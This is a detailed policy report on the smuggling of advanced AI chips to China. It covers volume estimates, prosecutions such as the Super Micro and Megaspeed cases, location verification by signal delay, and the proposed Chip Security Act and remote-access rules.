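Once a server has left the factory, the job of finding out where it went falls mainly to BIS. It's hard to say how well BIS does this, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. Published estimates run from about a hundred thousand to well over a million. Most start with the chips documented in a few court cases and press investigations, then add an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is usually larger than the documented number.

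### From a few cases to a national total

Chips vary a lot in computing power, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, thinks smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its researchers worked from two directions. On the export side they did the following:

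1. They listed the cases that prosecutors or journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. They marked this down, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived.
3. They divided by the share of all smuggling that they thought had come to light. Their central guess was 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%.

A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the last step. If half of the alleged computing power reached China and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 564,000. If they had found 10%, the total would be 1.4 million, and if they had found 80%, it would be 176,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives almost the same spread, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

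Nobody has measured that detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on research into how often tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%) are detected. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up 89% of the total from the list of cases, and the evidence on Megaspeed is that it imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites.

The other method starts with the dealers who sell the chips inside China, where the trade is legal. Journalists found 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by its estimate of how many chips each one sells, then raised the total a little to cover buyers who don't use a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000. This method has the wider range because a dealer might sell anywhere from 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

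Epoch AI took this second method largely from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025), which had estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. We can roughly reproduce that figure by taking the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, since about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, then started from the CNAS figure to make an estimate that also covers 2025. The three estimates agree fairly closely, but this is weak evidence because they share so much of their method.

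| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | 10% of training and 6% of inference capacity acquired that year |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | About 16% |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | About a third |

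(Inference means running a model after it has been trained.)

Estimates of the smuggled share of China's chips differ more than estimates of the number smuggled. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought legally or made for itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips would be 660,000 out of 1.86 million, or 35%. The low and high ends of the range give 19% and 57%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, but includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad. With this larger total, the same number of smuggled chips is a smaller share.

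People sometimes quote a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) attributes it to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which assumed that smugglers will obtain 4% of the chips American companies planned to produce. The figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 for 2025, so it in effect assumes that smuggling stays level.

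The highest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, measured by the electricity it needs. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides this by the rated power of a single processor and gets 1.5 million B200s, or 2.1 million H200s, which use less power. SemiAnalysis didn't explain what its gigawatts cover. If they include cooling and the rest of each server, the count could fall by about half. That would leave 750,000 B200s, still above the top of Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis's figure presumably also covers part of 2026.

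Nvidia rejects all of this. It told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of its products, "a drop in the bucket" (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Nvidia is comparing only the smuggling that has reached a court with tens of millions of chips worldwide. Half a percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, in line with the roughly 80,000 that Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro case. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But China has a small share of the world total, so an amount that hardly matters to Nvidia's sales can still be a third of China's computing power.

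### A gap in the customs records

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't require guessing a detection rate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs about a server's destination, but the Chinese importer has much less reason to lie because no one seems keen to enforce any Chinese law against importing it.

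The Super Micro servers cost about $31,000 per chip, according to Epoch AI. If every server in the $3.2 billion gap held AI chips at that price, the gap would represent about 100,000 chips moving through one country. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because two customs services often record the same goods differently, especially goods that only pass through a port, and some of the servers may not have held AI chips. Still, a gap this large fits the estimates in the hundreds of thousands much better than it fits a negligible number.

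### What the university records add

Chinese universities are the easiest buyers to identify because they publish their purchases. The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 that Reuters reviewed. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200s from a little-known local supplier. The university has been on the Entity List since 2001. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales did not change its status, and BIS would normally refuse a licence to sell it the chips.

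The same university also rented servers with H200, A100 and A800 chips from Chinese companies, under one contract to fine-tune AI models. Another university institute bought time on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Beihang University, which works on military aviation, bought four A800s.

The outright purchases that Reuters described add up to only 20 chips. C4ADS, an American non-profit that searched similar records, found only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Private companies buy far more and don't publish their contracts, so these records are a poor guide to the total.

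They are better evidence on who can get the chips. A control aimed at military use ought to work best against a university that BIS has listed for 25 years, yet that university could buy an H200 through an ordinary tender. BIS cannot do much about the last sale, which is between two Chinese parties inside China, so it has to stop the chip before it reaches the country.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu owned a company near Houston called Hao Global, which had been inactive since he founded it in 2014. In October 2024 it started ordering H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. Hao Global operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. By May 2025 Hsu had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of the chips.

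The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million from China. He exported the chips under false descriptions. The first shipment went to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, and Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025.

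Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. The US Attorney said investigators had kept about $100 million more from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The share they caught was probably lower than the two-thirds these figures suggest, because Hsu had paid the supplier only $53 million. It seems that most of the chips he paid for got through, and that most of the $100 million consisted of orders he never completed.

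Investigators had more success against a related network. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The next day, federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment before it left the country. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan over separate schemes that allegedly involved the same Hong Kong logistics company. Both men were in custody in December 2025 and are presumed innocent unless convicted.

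The easiest place to stop these chips was the sales office in North Carolina. A supplier that had looked into Hao Global would have found a company with almost no assets and no history of buying chips, much like the buyers described in BIS's published red flags.

### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men over a much larger scheme. Yih-Shyan Liaw had co-founded Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers, and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang Chang managed sales at its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor and broker.

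The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, directed by the defendants, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. The company allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. At that pace, the scheme moved as much in two or three days as Hsu did in seven months.

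Super Micro's own compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. The defendants showed them thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies that looked real. In December a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers supposedly in storage. The real ones had already gone to China, so the defendants used some of the same dummies again.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to break the export controls and to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, that his trial was set for 2 November, and that Chang is a fugitive. Liaw and Chang are presumed innocent. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three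 men.

If the allegations are right, both visits failed for the same two reasons. The buyer knew the visitors were coming and had time to prepare. The visitors also looked at machines in storage, so a box with the right serial number satisfied them. A server in use is much harder to fake, because an inspector can log in to it and measure the power it draws.

Asking where the servers would run would also have been a good test before the sale, because a company that can't name a data centre with enough power isn't buying them for itself. Prosecutors say the buyer didn't have the capacity to store or use what it was ordering. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the purchases, half of them B200s. If the other half were H100s or H200s, the chips alone would draw about 68 megawatts at full load, based on Nvidia's power ratings.

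Super Micro had a strong financial reason not to question the alleged front company. That customer accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

### How far BIS's inspections reach

The $2.5 billion that went through this one buyer is more than twelve times BIS's 2024 budget, which also had to cover export controls on aircraft parts, chemicals and machine tools.

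The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If BIS made the same number of checks each year, the share of new computing power they cover would fall to 40% of its starting level after one year and 16% after two.

Still, one competent visit can expose large-scale diversion at a site, because BIS only needs to check a small random sample of the chips. Suppose a company claims to have 1,000 servers in a data centre but has sent 100 of them to China. An inspector who picks 22 serial numbers at random, and makes the company switch those machines on, has about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If half of the servers are gone, five picks give a 97% chance. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, so a few dozen well-chosen visits a year to the biggest importers in the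 hub countries could cover much of the risk.

Smugglers could respond by splitting their orders among many small buyers. BIS would then catch fewer of these buyers, but each would need its own front company and bank account. A Chinese developer would also have to assemble a cluster from many small deliveries.

The timing of checks matters as much as their number, because a discovery made after the chips have shipped raises the detection rate without having stopped any of them. Commerce's officer visited the Southeast Asian buyer seven months after the busiest weeks of shipping. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes another late discovery. Prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with sending more than $300 million of hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The charges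 are unproven. His company received $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping firms in 2024, two years before his arrest.

According to Epoch AI, smugglers typically resell chips at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Under the assumptions of the earlier deterrence calculation, investigators who arrive after delivery would then have to catch between a quarter and half of all smugglers to make the trade unprofitable. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected, which is at the bottom of that range and includes cases that only journalists have uncovered, for which nobody has paid a penalty.

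A prison sentence could deter people whom a fine would not. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced Hsu, a Chinese national, to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The maximum sentence was ten years.

### Finding more of them

Unannounced visits would have made the dummy servers much harder to stage. But an American officer needs the Malaysian government's consent to enter a warehouse there, and a host government may take weeks to arrange a visit. A seller, by contrast, can write into the sales contract that its staff may arrive without notice, choose machines and switch them on, and that it will stop deliveries if the buyer refuses.

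Sellers already visit some installations. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order, arranged by a Chinese broker, that was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those 2,400 chips as smuggled. An installation check isn't meant to establish who owns the servers, and a single visit can't show where they will be a year later.

A duty to trace resale would go further. The seller would have to record each server's serial number, learn of any later sale, and check periodically that the server was still where the buyer said it was. Sellers are better placed to do this than BIS because they handle repairs and software support. But in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues against leaving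 the job to them. Super Micro did audit its customer, but one of the people accused of deceiving the auditors sat on Super Micro's own board. A tracing duty would need outside auditors, or at least compliance staff who don't answer to sales, and a penalty for a seller that fails to check.

Taiwan's experience suggests that approving buyers in advance is a poor substitute for inspections. In August 2026 prosecutors there indicted nine people over 130 servers containing B300s, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. The suspects allegedly declared Japan as the destination, and 74 of the servers reached China. One of the firms involved had been on a list of approved buyers.

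Paying informants could expose schemes that inspectors miss. Moving thousands of servers takes brokers, freight workers and warehouse staff, and any of them could report it. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, the $252 million penalty on Applied Materials would have earned an informant $25–76 million. But a shell company may have no money left to pay a penalty, so rewards in smuggling cases would need another source, such as the sale of seized chips.

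BIS could also make more use of public information. Chinese tenders name the suppliers, and the gap in the Malaysian statistics points to a route. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300s on China Telecom's network through monitoring software visible from outside, but couldn't tell where the chips were.

### How much leakage is tolerable?

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thinks it is unrealistic to expect watertight controls on something as small as a chip. He said in The Straits Times' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* that the main aim of the controls was "to throw sand in the gears" by making large clusters hard to build.

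Smuggled chips seem to cost buyers more. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 for each H200, more than twice the roughly $28,000 per chip in Hsu's shipments. Part of the difference is due to rising demand for AI chips worldwide.

Suppliers who rent out chips, however, probably got them for much less than the university's purchase price. The university paid 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to eight H200s, or about $1.50 per chip per hour if that covered one server around the clock. At that rate, a supplier who had bought at the university's price would need more than four and a half years of constant rental to recover it, before paying for electricity.

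The Super Micro allegations also weaken the argument about clusters. The $510 million of servers that allegedly left for China in roughly three weeks contained about 16,000 chips, at $31,000 per chip. Chips that arrive late are still useful. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still relied mainly on chips from the H100's generation.

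By Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggling gave China about 55% more computing power than it would have had otherwise. Halving smuggling would have left China with about 1.53 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.86 million, or 18% less. The real effect would have been smaller, because some buyers who couldn't get smuggled chips would have rented chips abroad.

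## Can a chip prove where it is?

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled visitors who were checking boxes and labels. A dummy could not have answered the messages used in location verification, which require a working chip with the right secret key. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, confirms that the right chip replied, and uses the delay to calculate how far away the chip could be.

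### From delay to distance

Advanced AI chips such as the H100 already hold a cryptographic key that is unique to each chip and confirms its identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a check that uses this key. It runs roughly like this:

1. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, such as a fresh random number.
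2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and records the round-trip time.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

The last step works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

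A chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it, because light travels 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. Signals in ordinary optical fibre cover only about 200 km per millisecond, the figure used in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shenzhen.

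Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip is usually much closer than the limit. Several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to combine the measurements. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a precision of 79 km in tests of a B200 with many servers nearby, and 298 km for an older Nvidia chip whose nearest server was farther away.

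That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it is harder to verify the location of a chip near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a server in Hanoi in under a millisecond to rule out a location across the border. Signing the reply uses up some of that time.

Satellite positioning would be more precise. But according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are too easy to fake.

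### Keys, servers and silent chips

The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone with physical access extracts it, another machine near the server could answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

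Avellar and Grunewald also warn that smugglers could use unusually fast connections to make a distant chip look closer. This would fool a server that compares the reply time with a typical network delay. No connection can carry a signal faster than light, so a regulator who wants proof should use the 1,500 km limit in the example, even though it is less precise.

The servers must also be trustworthy, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip designers to run them. They estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and running the network would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. The top of that range is only 0.5% of what the alleged front company in the Super Micro case spent on servers. But if Nvidia runs the network, BIS will be relying on a seller to report problems with its own customers, so BIS would need access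 to the raw records.

It is harder to decide what to do about chips that don't answer. A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply or none proves very little. The chip may be in China, or it may be in a box, switched off, broken, or in a data centre its owner keeps off the internet for security.

Breakdowns should explain only a few of the chips that stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 2,000 of them stopped responding in one month, the company would need to give a reason other than faulty hardware.

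BIS could then send an inspector or, as Avellar and Grunewald also propose, order the owner to ship a few randomly chosen chips to the nearest American embassy within 24–48 hours. An owner who had sent the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time.

A chip also can't respond to a location check while it is in transit or storage, which is when smugglers usually divert it, so the rules would need a deadline for new chips to respond. Suppose sellers had to stop supplying any buyer whose servers had not responded within 90 days of delivery. The front company in the Super Micro case allegedly spent an average of about $100 million a month, so at a steady pace it would have received $300–400 million worth of servers before sales stopped.

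But the pace was uneven, and servers worth $510 million allegedly left for China in about three weeks, much too quickly for enforcers to respond under a 90-day rule. Limiting how much a new buyer can order before its first servers make contact would address this.

Location verification can't show who is using a chip or for what purpose. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, verification will correctly show that the chips are there. It also can't recover the chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

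### Trials and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald describe a "rudimentary" version that researchers have built for the H100, and think a full system could be running in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method as highly feasible, but allows two to four years. The difference may partly reflect purpose, since a system for checking governments has to withstand more capable cheats than one for checking smugglers. Grunewald's employer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has also promoted the idea for years.

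CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found signal checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. This makes sense because signal checks can clear most honest buyers cheaply, leaving inspectors free to visit the sites that don't respond.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose to install to monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing location checks based on the communication delay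 between a chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

Optional software does little to stop smuggling, because smugglers won't use it. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, those companies will have to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

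The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the tens of millions that Nvidia has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. The requirement also seems not to cover a front company that buys from a reseller and doesn't claim to be a cloud provider.

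### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the Act had undergone "minimal changes", but negotiators had not yet released the final text. Its details may therefore differ from the version that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the Act's sponsors, proposed in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

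Huizenga's version covers data-centre AI chips, and computers containing them, that go to any foreign country. Each must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country such as China. The permitted mechanisms are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable (American companies must also certify that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips)
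- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary of Commerce chooses among these methods and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could require signal checks from a new buyer in Malaysia but accept written declarations from an American cloud company's data centre in Germany.

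If the Act becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have to report to Congress on the options by July 2027 and propose regulations by September. The requirement and the final regulations are due by December 2027. Commerce then has until December 2028 to assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed, and up to two more years to require them if it chooses to.

The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) was stricter than the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Rehman (2026) compared the two in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's June text loosened one more requirement.

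| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Permitted mechanisms | Location verification | Audits, location checks and others | Audits, location checks and others |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Must Commerce require the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate? | Yes | No | No |
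| Duty to report chips that fail a check | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Optional |

The last row matters most for signal checks because, if nobody has to tell BIS when a chip stops responding, a smuggler's best option is to disconnect it. Commerce can still require such reports by regulation, and it should, because signal checks hardly work without them.

The Act also lets Commerce keep a register of each chip's location and current user. Commerce can waive the Act's requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its other powers have failed to deal with a large supply of uncontrolled foreign chips. It must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

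### Is tracking feasible?

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argues that China's AI industry still relies heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, and that the Act would protect the American lead (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to explore location verification (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*), but by November 2026 the administration had not endorsed the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

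The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, the reaction from Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this."

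Foster's account is open to doubt because he wants the bill to pass, Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about it. But Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later supports him, since a company that requires some customers to verify their chips' location presumably thinks it can be done. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because the published trials are small and Fleet Intelligence has mostly run at companies that chose to install it.

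### Suspicion in Beijing

Buyers may also worry about what else a chip that reports its location can do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its China-market H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions, as well as claims that remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

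The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. Huizenga's text is weaker. It provides that nothing in the Act may be construed to direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. This leaves in place any power Commerce may have under other laws to require a kill switch.

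American lawmakers are considering further steps that would do little to reassure Beijing. The second assessment must examine ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify that licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the method, also raised the possibility that regulators could one day remotely lock chips found in restricted places.

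Measuring a signal's delay doesn't require any ability to switch the chip off. But Chinese officials can't easily confirm that a chip's software does only what Nvidia claims, and the suspicion that it does more gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose domestic chips. Losing those buyers would now cost Nvidia less than it would have in 2025, because the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It could lose more if customers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia became suspicious too.

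Signal checks would add little for chips sold legally to China, because an error of 79 km is too large to show whether a licensed H200 has moved from a company in Beijing to a military laboratory across the city.

### Is the Act too weak?

Rehman, who has no legal training and describes her analysis as "not deeply researched", makes two objections that the Act's text supports. First, the Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Second, four years could pass before Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms.

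Commerce could largely fix both problems itself. Huizenga's version doesn't bar unannounced audits, and Commerce could act before the deadlines. But it will hear from chip companies that would prefer the least demanding option.

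## Can rented computing power be controlled?

A location check can't catch a Chinese company that rents chips abroad, and until November 2026 renting them usually broke no American rule.

### Why renting was lawful

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that one party sends to another. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad sends its own program and data to the data centre and gets the results back, but the chips never move. BIS had therefore advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity. Companies and their lawyers cited that advice widely, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule.

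Whether a chip export needed a licence depended on who received the hardware. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive an H100, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance in May. But an independent Singaporean company could buy the same chip without a licence and rent it to the Chinese parent.

An older rule covers chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says this always included cases where the Chinese company was the real purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves, even if they had understood it more narrowly. Under BIS's reading, renting 40% of a data centre's computing power to a Chinese company was probably allowed, but renting out 60% may have put the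 chip exporter in breach.

The Institute for Progress has estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate for the chips inside China at the end of 2025 is 1.86 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips would have to add about 620,000 to make up a quarter of the total, which is nearly as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by then. The institute's estimate is a projection of what could happen, and it is hard to check because customs services don't record rentals.

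Renting also suits a developer better than smuggling in some ways. The developer pays no smuggler's premium and gets a working cluster that someone else maintains. But the owner can cut off access at any time.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, operates data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and says that it conducts lawful business and complies with US export controls. The case went roughly like this:

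- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity while it was monitoring for diverted chips, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.
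- **October 2025:** Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate the company.
- **23 November 2026:** BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government told other companies to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, saying other agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (CBS News, *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*). Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), a reposted news summary, lists those agencies as the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative. It also reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce in a letter of delaying action on repeated security warnings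 that began in autumn 2025.

Commerce and the Justice Department replied with a joint statement describing their actions since 2024. It's normal for investigators to delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025, when agents came to its premises. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, so the delay wasn't specific to Megaspeed.

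The immediate push for the listing came from a scandal. In November 2026 news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Alice Huang (no relation), who had left Megaspeed. American officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and the attorney general has said the Justice Department has not confirmed it. Bessent's complaint about Commerce followed those reports, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and the listing came about two weeks after the reports. Democratic lawmakers have since opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's investigation.

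The listing seems to cover Nvidia's advanced AI chips, although Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, says it will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. BIS left out a designation, known as Footnote 4, that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate foreign direct product rule already puts advanced AI chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. The listing therefore applies to them, with a presumption of denial, and the omission leaves a gap only for weaker foreign-made chips.

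### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a week before it listed Megaspeed. The rule took effect on 19 November. Its text says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. The scandal may explain the timing, but lawyers had expected much of the content for a while.

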